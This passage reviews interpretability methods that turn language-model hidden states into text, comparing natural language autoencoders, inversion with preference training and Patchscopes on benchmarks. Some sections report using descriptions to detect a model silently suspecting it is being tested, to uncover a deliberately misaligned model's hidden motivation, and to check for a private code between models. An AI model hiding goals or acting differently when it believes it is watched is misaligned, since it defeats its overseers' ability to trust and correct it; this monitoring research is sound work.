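Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. A trained autoencoder may be reusable, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model.

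### Results on Qwen3-8B

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the method on a smaller open model. Mossing also worked on the original paper, so the replication is not fully independent, but the paper gives a complete set of training choices.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Studied model and source layer | Qwen3-8B, layer 24 |
| Warm start | 5 positions in each of 100,000 web documents, with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
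| Reinforcement learning | 500 steps, 256 hidden states per step |
| Descriptions per hidden state | 8 |
| Longest source text | 300 tokens |
| Longest description | 150 tokens |
| Training runs | 3 |

Each run therefore produces about a million descriptions of 128,000 hidden states. One source text announces a campus event with Cornell gift cards as a prize and breaks off at "the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". The description of the last hidden state correctly mentions a university event, the Korean language and the final words "awareness of". But it leaves out Cornell and places the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which the announcement doesn't mention.

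Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved sharply over the first 100 steps, but some later fell even though reconstruction kept improving. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method of solving it. Descriptions did this less often at the end of training than earlier. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may be useful to a reader but add little to the reconstruction, so training replaces it with information that adds more. This seems plausible, and it means one can't choose the best version of an autoencoder by its FVE alone.

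### How this differs from inversion

Writing "Berkeley" instead of "Cornell" would directly increase an inversion model's loss. A natural language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the vector from its text, so the same mistake would increase its loss only if it made the reconstructed vector worse.

This freedom is also the method's main attraction. An inversion model can only output the text the studied model has read, while a description can also include what the model is about to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

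The two methods overlap somewhat. A description that copied the source text would also let the reconstructor rebuild the vector, and the descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this copying by using source texts longer than the longest possible description. In the Qwen3-8B replication, the longest run copied from the source averaged 2.8 tokens.

### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

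Suppose a trained verbalizer always names the right university. Now change it so that it writes "Berkeley" wherever it would have written "Cornell", and the other way round. Change the reconstructor too, so that it reverses the exchange before reading. If $\sigma$ is the exchange of the two names and AV is the original verbalizer, the new pair gives

$$\mathrm{AR}(\sigma(\sigma(\mathrm{AV}(h)))) = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)).$$

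The reconstructed vectors and the FVE are the same as before, but the descriptions now name the wrong university every time. The penalty for moving away from the warm start would discourage this, but only because Claude's summaries had the names right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the hidden state, but not that it describes the state correctly.

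A complete exchange of names is unlikely in practice, but false details may still hurt reconstruction very little. If the verbalizer often gets names wrong, the reconstructor can learn to give them little weight, so the choice of name hardly matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this: deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

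Much of the vector can also be rebuilt from the end of the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description that quotes the last few words correctly and invents the rest could therefore score quite well.

An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B came close to testing this. The researchers asked Claude to write deliberately implausible descriptions for the warm start, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The resulting autoencoder had nearly the same FVE as one with an ordinary warm start (0.68 compared with 0.70), but Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. The implausible descriptions in the warm start had almost always quoted the final words correctly, which probably explains a good part of the autoencoder's FVE.

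### Choosing the right state and choosing the true claim

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference on one released autoencoder built on Qwen2.5-7B. The test gives a description $c$ to the reconstructor and compares the result with the actual hidden state:

$$s(c) = \cos(\mathrm{AR}(c), h).$$

To test identification, Denamganaï compared the description of a hidden state from each of 40 conversations with descriptions from eight other conversations. The right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

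The harder test compares the description with a copy in which another language model has changed one claim, for example from trademark to copyright, but kept at least 96% of the wording. The original scored higher in 60.2% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance and could easily be luck.

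The gap is large, but the second figure probably makes the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but these verbalizers often invent details. Suppose the text is about Cornell, the original description mentions Berkeley and the altered one mentions Stanford. Both are wrong, so there is no reason for the reconstructor to favour either, and each pair like this pulls the result towards 50%. The reconstructor was also trained on this verbalizer's own wording, which may bias the result in the other direction, towards the original descriptions. Using only claims that the conversation confirms would remove the first problem, and would be fairly easy because all the changed claims concern the conversation, not the model's reasoning.

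Denamganaï also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Rewording a description without changing its meaning hurt reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with one from another conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor doesn't depend on unusual wording or word order. These tests would not detect the swap of Cornell and Berkeley, because paraphrases and translations keep the names.

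### Evidence that descriptions are more than labels

Editing a description can test whether its words mean what they appear to mean. In the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words such as "carrot" and "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors and added it to the hidden state at the line break:

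$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the hidden state outright with the reconstruction of the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did change it in Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at another layer.

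This result counts against the idea that the two models used "mouse" to stand for something else. If they had, the edit should have pushed Opus 4.6 towards that other thing. But adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it would otherwise have written.

A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit included no number. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added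 vector may simply act like a prompt that says even numbers carry a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that this part of the hidden state influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The weaker reading seems right, especially since small changes in the prompt affected the behaviour and it didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Evidence from outside the autoencoder is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in a check that didn't involve the autoencoder, which is good evidence that the descriptions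 can reflect something real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects a test without mentioning it. They checked the descriptions at 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate among ordinary coding sessions was 4%. When they made the test prompts more realistic, the rate in the evaluations fell, or at least didn't rise. Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state representing only an artificial style or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way. So the descriptions can help distinguish tests from normal use, but they don't show that the model believes it is in a test.

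Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur at several positions, because true claims recur more often than false ones. Broad claims are also more reliable than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. These figures cover only claims about the input, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's internal processing.

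Descriptions with many errors can still be useful for generating ideas. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator with access to descriptions uncovered the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have come partly from its own weights rather than the hidden states.

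### Rewarding true statements

An obvious remedy is to reward true claims as well as good reconstructions. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the source text and with several possible continuations, and give it an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9. The new reward is

$$r' = r + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213.$$

When the researchers used such supervision throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, the Korean event became an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. Adding the reward only for 50 steps at the end worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the hidden states.

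*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes a simpler reward based only on exact matches with the source text. It reports more truthful descriptions that keep the information needed for reconstruction, though only on Qwen 3.6-27B. An exact match also doesn't guarantee a true claim, because a name from the text can appear in a false sentence.

Neither reward can check claims about the studied model's own processing. Bazzani and Mossing's version neither rewards nor penalizes such claims. The verbalizer may become accurate about the announcement while remaining unreliable about how the model processes it, and a reader who checks only the claims about the announcement would trust the verbalizer too much.

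Denamganaï suggests training on the harder comparison by rewarding descriptions that favour a true account over one that differs in a single claim. This would target the weakness in the test above, but someone still has to know which account is true. Gong and colleagues already compare candidates when scoring phrases against a hidden state. They also check whether the ranking changes when they keep the candidates fixed and swap in another hidden state. A similar check for full descriptions would at least show whether a particular claim depends on the hidden state.

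Giving the verbalizer more input can also improve its scores. Bazzani and Mossing added the states from other layers and a summary of earlier positions, which helped on several tests. The output then no longer describes one hidden state, so these scores shouldn't be compared with those of single-state methods. When they supplied the states of 12 neighbouring positions, the longest run of tokens copied from the source also rose, from 2.8 to 11.2 on average, which brings the method closer to inversion.

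### Reconstructing the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) returns to inversion. Its method, AVPO, reconstructs the source text from one hidden state without access to any question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the text contained the necessary information.

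The first stage resembles Rep2Text, which the same group developed, but the adapter produces 64 vectors. Ordinary training treats every token as equally important, so a wrong name costs about as much as a wrong "the". AVPO therefore adds a second stage, in which the inverter writes eight reconstructions for each hidden state and each one gets the score

$$R = \lambda_g G + \lambda_d D + \lambda_a A.$$

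$G$ measures whether a language model can answer a question about the text's main point from the reconstruction, and $D$ does the same for a detail. $A$ is the overlap in proper nouns and numbers between the reconstruction and the source. For example, if the source describes an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner in March 2002, leaving out Reiner or naming a different host lowers $A$. The weights add up to 1.

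Training then uses pairs of a better reconstruction $z^+$ and a worse one $z^-$. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the inverter in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this round and $\beta$ is 0.1. The inverter becomes more likely to write the better version and less likely to write the worse one.

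Zhao and colleagues tested this on texts of up to 64 tokens, including news, scientific writing and chat messages. The methods below read hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from the layer where that method worked best. UAV is a question-answering reader that uses the same kind of adapter as AVPO. Repetition is the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences are repeats.

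| Method | Verbalizer | Main point | Detail | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Llama | 0.018 | 0.036 | – |
| SelfIE | Llama | 0.108 | 0.132 | – |
| Activation Oracle | Llama | 0.380 | 0.465 | – |
| LatentQA | Llama | 0.422 | 0.527 | – |
| UAV | Llama | 0.454 | 0.531 | – |
| AVPO, before preferences | Llama | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.6% |
| AVPO, after four rounds | Llama | 0.593 | 0.624 | 28.4% |
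| AVPO, before preferences | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 | 0.433 | 1.5% |
| AVPO, after four rounds | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.623 | 36.6% |

Every trained method did far better than the two patching methods, which suggests that training helps a lot on this task. Plain inversion did slightly worse than LatentQA and UAV, but preference training put it ahead by up to 17 percentage points on the main point and 9 on details. Zhao and colleagues report that training only on the better reconstructions gave little benefit, so the comparison with worse ones seems to matter.

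The size of AVPO's lead is less certain, because Qwen3-32B provided the rewards for the first two parts of the score and also graded the final test. AVPO could therefore adapt to this judge over several rounds of training, which the other methods could not. Another reason for doubt is that the outputs grew more repetitive. When Mistral-Small-24B was both the studied model and the verbalizer, 55.5% of them were highly repetitive after four rounds. Reconstructions also became much longer, so part of the gain may come from giving the question-answering model more guesses to choose from. Using a different judge and limiting length would make the comparison fairer.

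Zhao and colleagues also report that AVPO invented patient names far less often than the question-answering readers did on clinical summaries, a kind of text it hadn't trained on. GPT-4.1-mini graded this test instead of AVPO's usual judge, so the result is less likely to reflect what AVPO had learned about that judge. The result is consistent with the name-and-number reward, which lowers the score for every name that isn't in the source. The main comparison doesn't include natural language autoencoders, so it's unclear whether they recover more or less of a text than AVPO.

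## Which method recovers more, and for which kinds of fact?

Inversion did far better than patching when Zhao and colleagues asked questions about what a text said. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on six kinds of fact that the text doesn't state, such as the currency of a country it mentions, using one hidden state per item. Their better inverter matched or beat Patchscopes, the patching method, on currencies, the origins of dishes and the makers of products. Patchscopes did better on athletes and constellations, but it had up to 32 attempts at each item. With a single attempt, it did worse than the inverter on almost every kind of fact.

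### The relation dataset

The facts come from a collection that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. The collection covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). To get hidden states in context, Ghandeharioun and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for passages that mention each subject. Li and colleagues reused Ghandeharioun and colleagues' data code for six relations, or feature categories.

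| Category | Facts in the original collection | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 30 | 128 |
| Dish to country | 30 | 36 |
| Athlete to position | 952 | 1,344 |
| Athlete to sport | 318 | 1,088 |
| Product to maker | 522 | 864 |
| Star to constellation | 362 | 176 |

The currency test has 128 items but only 30 countries, so it must use several passages for the same country. The test on athletes' sports must also use several passages for the same athlete, so both tests cover fewer different facts than they have items. Two-thirds of all items are about athletes.

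The food category is the weakest. Li and colleagues describe the task as predicting a food from a country, but their reading prompts are for the reverse, predicting a country from a dish. One of the passages for the Vietnamese soup pho is about a battalion that gave up a place called Pho Lai, presumably because the passages were found by searching only for the word. With 36 items, one such mistake can change the result by almost three percentage points.

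The position of the hidden state also matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the state at the subject's last token, while Li and colleagues describe both methods as reading the last token of the text. In "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," the last token is the comma. The vector there can depend on "New Zealand", but it is less likely to contain facts about the country than the vector at the name itself.

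### What counts as correct

Both groups count an answer as correct if the expected object appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens. Li and colleagues ignore capitalization.

This scoring rule can count wrong answers as correct. For the New Zealand coin, one patching readout began with the peso and its 100 centavos, then gave the US dollar as the official currency. If the expected answer is stored as "dollar", this output counts as correct. In a separate test with invented facts, Li and colleagues found a Ministral output that counted as correct only because the answer appeared inside a longer word. The rule also gives no credit for a correct answer that starts at the 21st token.

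### Patchscopes against a linear probe

By category, the GPT-J comparison of Ghandeharioun and colleagues came out as follows, in percentages averaged over source layers.

| Category | Probe | Patchscopes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish to country | 5.1 | 63.8 | +58.7 |
| Company to chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 | +42.8 |
| Task to tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | +38.0 |
| Fruit to outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | +35.5 |
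| Country to currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | +33.3 |
| Substance to phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | +18.1 |
| Product to maker | 58.9 | 63.2 | +4.3 |
| Star to constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | +0.9 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | +0.6 |
| Athlete to position | 75.9 | 72.2 | −3.7 |
| Athlete to sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | −7.5 |
| Object to broader class | 65.6 | 54.8 | −10.8 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that only the first six differences are significant in favour of patching, and only the last is significant in favour of the probe.

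Patchscopes gains most over the probe where the probe has the least training data. Half of the categories had fewer than 40 items, and the right country for a dish or the right chief executive was probably often missing from the probe's labels. The probe did slightly better on athletes' positions, which had many examples for a small number of answers. It scored zero in seven further categories, including countries' capitals and largest cities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left these out of the main comparison because the probe had too few training examples. Leaving them out favored the probe, since Patchscopes scored between 14% and 68% on them.

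A shortage of labels may not be the whole explanation, though. Hernandez and colleagues tested a linear method that has no fixed list of answers. For each relation, they computed

$$\mathrm{LRE}(h) = \beta W h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token and $W$ is an average Jacobian, as in the J-lens, but computed from eight examples of this one relation. The constant $\beta$ corrects for slopes that come out too small. Unembedding the result ranks the whole vocabulary, so any token can be the answer.

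This linear function agreed with GPT-J's own next token about 78% of the time for an athlete's sport. None of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried, including this one, got above 6% for a company's chief executive, although GPT-J could name the executives of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest agreement were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these sets of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

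Patching sends the vector through the model's remaining layers, which aren't linear, so it could recover a company's chief executive where linear methods fail. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Patchscopes had up to 28 attempts and 20 tokens for each answer, while the linear function had one attempt at the answer's first token.

### Reconstructing the text, then answering from it

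To get answers from their inverters, Li and colleagues add a second stage, much as AVPO does.

1. They run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the source text and save the last token's state after layer 15.
2. An inversion model writes a reconstruction of the text from this vector.
3. A copy of Llama receives the reconstruction and the reading prompt, but no hidden state, and generates an answer.

Suppose the reconstruction is "released in the United States on September 23, 2003." The date is wrong, but Llama can still answer "dollar" from the country alone. The reading prompt doesn't name the subject, so Llama must also infer which thing in the text the question is about.

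They used two answering models, the ordinary Llama and a Llama they had fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions with the source text in place of hidden states. Each inverter column in the table lists the ordinary model's score first, then the fine-tuned model's. All scores are percentages.

| Category | Patchscopes, any insertion layer | Patchscopes, one insertion layer | T5-Base inverter | Llama inverter |
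|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 31 | 11 | 44 / 42 | 23 / 25 |
| Dish to country | 21 | 9 | 25 / 33 | 22 / 22 |
| Athlete to position | 41 | 8 | 21 / 22 | 26 / 24 |
| Athlete to sport | 73 | 16 | 49 / 32 | 47 / 31 |
| Product to maker | 32 | 7 | 39 / 32 | 30 / 27 |
| Star to constellation | 28 | 6 | 5 / 8 | 5 / 9 |

The first Patchscopes column is an average over source layers 1 to 15, while the inverters use only layer 15. The second column is for source layer 15, with insertion at the verbalizer's first layer.

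With any-layer scoring, the T5-Base inverter beats Patchscopes by 11 to 13 points on currency and by 4 to 12 points on food, though the food lead is at most five dishes. On products, it ties Patchscopes or leads by up to 7 points. The Llama inverter is slightly behind Patchscopes on currency and products, but Li and colleagues don't find these differences significant. Both inverters are far behind Patchscopes on athletes and constellations.

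Patchscopes scores higher overall, but the size of its lead depends on how the scores are averaged. With equal weight for each category, it scores 38%, against about 31% for the T5-Base inverter with the ordinary Llama. With equal weight for each item, the gap widens to 47% against 34%, because so many of the items are athletes.

The result for products is fragile. When Li and colleagues repeated the patching test with updated code, Patchscopes reached 45% on them, ahead of both inverters. Results are similar with Ministral-8B-Instruct as the answering model, but the scores below are for the ordinary Ministral.

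| Category | Patchscopes, any insertion layer | T5-Base inverter | Ministral inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 14 | 30 | 27 |
| Dish to country | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Athlete to position | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Athlete to sport | 61 | 44 | 43 |
| Product to maker | 47 | 31 | 30 |
| Star to constellation | 15 | 3 | 7 |

Inversion again recovers clearly more than patching on currency, and less on athletes and constellations. On products, it is now about 16 percentage points behind. It is nominally ahead on food, but only by four correct answers to two out of 36 items (11% to 5%).

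Currency is the only category where inversion has a substantial lead with both models. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. On GPT-J, Patchscopes got 63.8% of dishes right, its biggest advantage over the probe, but it got only 21% right on Llama and 1% on Ministral. These experiments differ in model, token position, range of source layers and choice of facts, so a low score for a kind of fact in one of them doesn't mean that patching is bad at that kind of fact in general.

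### Lost names

One reason for the pattern is probably that the inverters lose uncommon names. The T5-Base and Llama inverters were each given the last token of "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow,". T5-Base produced text about the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan, and Llama produced text about George and William Boolas. Both reconstructions still describe siblings with a shared surname, but an answering model can't work out Eric Snow's sport, basketball, from the name Joe Swan.

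Country names are much more common in the training texts, and a wrong reconstruction often still contains the right country. Sports are somewhere in between. A reconstruction may omit the athlete but still include a league, stadium or score that identifies the sport. This would explain why inversion with the ordinary Llama gets nearly half of the sports right, but only about a quarter of the positions, which usually require knowing the player.

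An experiment with more hidden states supports this explanation. An inverter given the states of all tokens produced nearly perfect reconstructions, and the ordinary Llama answered from them as follows.

| Category | From one state (T5-Base inverter) | From all states (Llama inverter) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 44 | 82 |
| Dish to country | 25 | 59 |
| Athlete to position | 21 | 58 |
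| Athlete to sport | 49 | 76 |
| Product to maker | 39 | 68 |
| Star to constellation | 5 | 42 |

The answering model and the reading prompts are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the reconstructions. The loss is greatest for constellations, where accuracy drops to about an eighth. It is smallest for sports, as we would expect if the reconstructions preserve the general topic of a text better than its names.

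The right-hand column also gives a rough limit on what this procedure can achieve. Even with an almost exact copy of the text, Llama gives the right constellation less than half the time. Some of these failures may come from the reading prompt or the length limit, but Llama's weights probably don't encode the constellations of many of the stars, and a better inverter wouldn't fix that.

Patching also depends on the verbalizer's knowledge, because later layers can add facts to an inserted vector. The scores therefore compare how well each method produces the right answer from the vector and Llama's own knowledge combined.

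### Few possible answers

Most professional athletes play one of a handful of sports, which also helps Patchscopes. A verbalizer that names different sports at different insertion layers will often name the right one by chance.

Li and colleagues tested this effect on invented people whose attributes they had shuffled, so that a name gives no clue to the answer. They asked Llama the same question 32 times with different random seeds, without inserting a hidden state, and counted an item as correct if any answer was right.

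| Attribute | 32 attempts without a hidden state | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite sport | 19 | 24 |
| Favourite board game | 19 | 27 |
| Favourite music genre | 7 | 10 |
| Country | 3 | 9 |
| Favourite drink | 0 | 1 |
| Favourite food | 0 | 0 |

Guessing alone reproduces most of Patchscopes' score on sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to Llama's wordy answers. That is possible, but the results in the table are also consistent with a small contribution from the hidden states.

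Guessing probably accounts for some of the 24-point lead over inversion on real athletes. It is unlikely to account for the whole 73%, because that score is far above 19% and the vectors come from texts that often reveal the sport. Guessing explains less for constellations, because there are 88 of them and 32 random guesses would rarely include the right one. The lost names seem more important there.

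### Up to 32 attempts per item

Li and colleagues, like Ghandeharioun and colleagues, count an item as correct for a source layer if patching into any insertion layer produces the right answer. Llama has 32 layers, so patching allows up to 32 attempts per item at each source layer, while inversion allows only one reconstruction and one answer.

If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of them is right would be

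$$1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

If attempts were independent, a method that is right on 1% of them would then score 28%. Real attempts all start from the same vector, so they aren't independent and the actual gain is smaller. For currency, independent attempts at the single-layer test's 11% success rate would give 98%, but Patchscopes scored 31%.

The any-layer score is a reasonable measure of whether the verbalizer can get the answer from this vector at one or more layers. It doesn't measure how often a researcher's readout will be right, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 32 outputs is correct.

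With one source layer and one insertion layer, Patchscopes falls to between 6% and 16% in every category. Inversion does better in 22 of the 24 comparisons in Li and colleagues' table, so their claim that it "always" does is slightly too strong. The two exceptions are on constellations with the ordinary Llama, where both inverters score 5% and Patchscopes scores 6%. That difference is at most three of the 176 items, so it's practically a tie. In their other set of scores for this setting, Patchscopes gets 4% on constellations, and inversion wins every comparison. Inversion also wins every reported comparison with Ministral.

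The single-layer comparison may be unfair to Patchscopes because nobody chose the insertion layer for its accuracy. A sensible user would try all insertion layers on some practice items and keep the best one. At a given source layer, the score with that insertion layer can't be higher than the any-layer score. The two Patchscopes columns therefore give a range for it, though only a rough one, because the any-layer scores are averages over several source layers.

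On currency, the T5-Base inverter scores 42% to 44%, above Patchscopes' range of 11% to 31%. The inverter is also above Patchscopes' range on food, though there are few items, and above it or level with its top on products. The comparison is undecided for athletes, because the inverter's 32% to 49% on sport is well inside Patchscopes' range of 16% to 73%. On constellations, Patchscopes is probably level or ahead.

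Giving inversion 32 attempts too would also make the comparison fairer. The inverter could sample 32 different reconstructions, and Llama could answer from each. This would probably raise the inversion scores most for sports, where a few guesses cover most of the possible answers.

Trying every layer also takes a lot of computing time, which partly offsets the advantage of needing no training. With 15 source layers and 32 insertion layers, each category requires 480 runs. Li and colleagues estimate that the six categories take about 100 GPU-hours with Llama, while training one single-state inverter takes about 190 and testing it takes less than one.

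### The 20-token limit

The length limit puts inversion at a disadvantage. An ordinary chat model may begin by restating the question or commenting on the text, so the answer may come after the 20th token. In patching, the verbalizer continues an unfinished phrase such as "The official currency of x", so it tends to reach the answer sooner. Li and colleagues expect that a longer limit or a more concise answering model would raise the inversion scores.

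The fine-tuned answering model was trained to answer questions briefly, so if wordiness were the main problem, it should do better than the ordinary Llama in most categories. It did better on constellations with both inverters and on food with T5-Base, but scored 16 to 17 points lower on sports. This doesn't settle the question, because fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at using imperfect texts. Scoring the same answers at 20, 50 and 100 tokens would show directly how many correct ones the limit cuts off. The patching outputs would need to be scored at the same lengths, since 32 longer outputs would also contain more accidental matches.

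## How do the results change with the layer?

Li and colleagues compared patching from fifteen source layers with inversion from only one. The more the scores change with the layer, the more this difference matters. Patching involves two layers. The source layer determines which vector the researcher reads. After layer 2, the vector at "States" may represent little more than a name, while after layer 30 it may mostly represent a prediction of the next word. The insertion layer determines how much more processing the vector gets.

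If the vector stays fixed and only the insertion layer varies, any change in the score must come from the verbalizer. Varying only the source layer tests what the studied model has computed by that layer, but also whether the verbalizer can use a vector from there.

With inversion, only the source layer can vary, because the vector always enters at the decoder's input. The researcher trains a new adapter or inverter for each source layer, so it can learn that layer's format. A patching verbalizer gets no such training, so when patching gets worse at late source layers, the information may be gone or may just be in a form the verbalizer can't use. Lost information is a more likely explanation when inversion gets worse, though not a certain one.

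### When both layers change together

Two of the Patchscopes experiments insert each state at the layer it came from. Each later source layer therefore leaves one less layer of processing after the insertion, so the results combine the effects of the source layer and the remaining processing. One of these experiments is the token-repetition test, where patching predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upward.

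At the last layer, all three methods should return the model's own prediction, because no layers remain. Patching can therefore have an advantage only at intermediate layers, where the vector already contains the relevant information from the text and the lenses still skip many layers. The largest gains, in layers 18 to 22, fit this explanation. Layer 10 is a less meaningful threshold than it looks, because it is a third of the way through GPT-J but only a quarter of the way through the 40-layer LLaMA2 13B.

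Ghandeharioun and colleagues also measured surprisal, $-\log p^L(\tilde t)$, where $\tilde t$ is the token the method ranks first and $p^L$ is the model's actual output distribution. If the model gives "in" a probability of 0.5 and "when" 0.2, a method that picks "when" is wrong, but its surprisal is only 1.6. Picking a token with a probability of 0.001 would give a surprisal of 6.9. Patching also did better on this measure, so its lead doesn't depend on treating all wrong tokens alike.

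In the entity descriptions, the readout for "Diana, Princess of Wales" changed from a country to a royal title and then, at layer 6, to Diana herself. Other names in the published examples needed fewer layers.

| Name | Model | Earlier description | First layer with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | Vicuna 13B | a unit of measurement | 2 |
| Dwayne Johnson | Vicuna 13B | Johnson & Johnson | 3 |
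| Queen Victoria | Vicuna 13B | Victoria's Secret | 3 |
| Paris Hilton | Vicuna 13B | Hilton Hotels | 5 |
| Diana, Princess of Wales | Vicuna 13B | title of the Prince of Wales's wife | 6 |
| George Washington | Pythia 12B | Washington, D.C. | 3 |
| Nineteen Eighty-Four | Pythia 12B | a football club | 4 |
| Alexander the Great | Pythia 12B | Wall Street | 5 |

Longer names seem to take more layers, which makes sense if attention has to bring information from more tokens to the last position. But eight selected examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

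The improvement over the first few layers must come mostly from the source layer. If the vector represented only "Wales", no choice of insertion layer could reliably lead the verbalizer to name Diana. The exact layer at which the vector starts to represent Diana is less certain, since the verbalizer may name her as soon as the vector represents "Princess of Wales".

The average scores rose until about layer 5 and then declined, but they cover only the first ten of Vicuna 13B's 40 layers. Inserting every state at layer 2, for example, would show whether the scores decline because later vectors are harder to describe or because of placeholder contamination.

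### Varying the two layers separately

For attribute queries such as "The largest city in x", Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the source and insertion layers separately. For each kind of fact, they plotted GPT-J's success rates for all pairs of layers as a heatmap. The rates are highest when both layers are early or in the middle, and lower when either is late.

The test's design partly explains the high scores at the earliest source layers. Suppose the subject is "France", encoded as a single token. After layer 1, its vector is still close to the token's embedding, so inserting it at layer 1 is nearly the same as typing "France" into the reading prompt. The test includes only facts that GPT-J could state from such a prompt, so the readout should usually work. This also explains why patching consistently beat the linear probe at early source layers. The probe could use only what was already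 in the vector, while patching could use almost the whole model to retrieve the attribute.

Nearly all the cases where the probe did better were at late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the vectors there shift towards predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder to reach. In support, they cite Hernandez and colleagues, whose linear method also became less accurate in late layers, except when the attribute was itself the next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a better mapping function might recover the attribute, and they don't conclude that the vectors have lost it.

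The size of the layer effect depends on the kind of fact. The standard deviation of patching accuracy across source layers was 18.7 percentage points for the inside colour of a fruit, but 1.7 for the phase of a substance. A substance has only a few possible phases, so lucky guesses are likely with any-layer scoring. A flat curve may therefore reflect easy scoring rather than how well the information survives.

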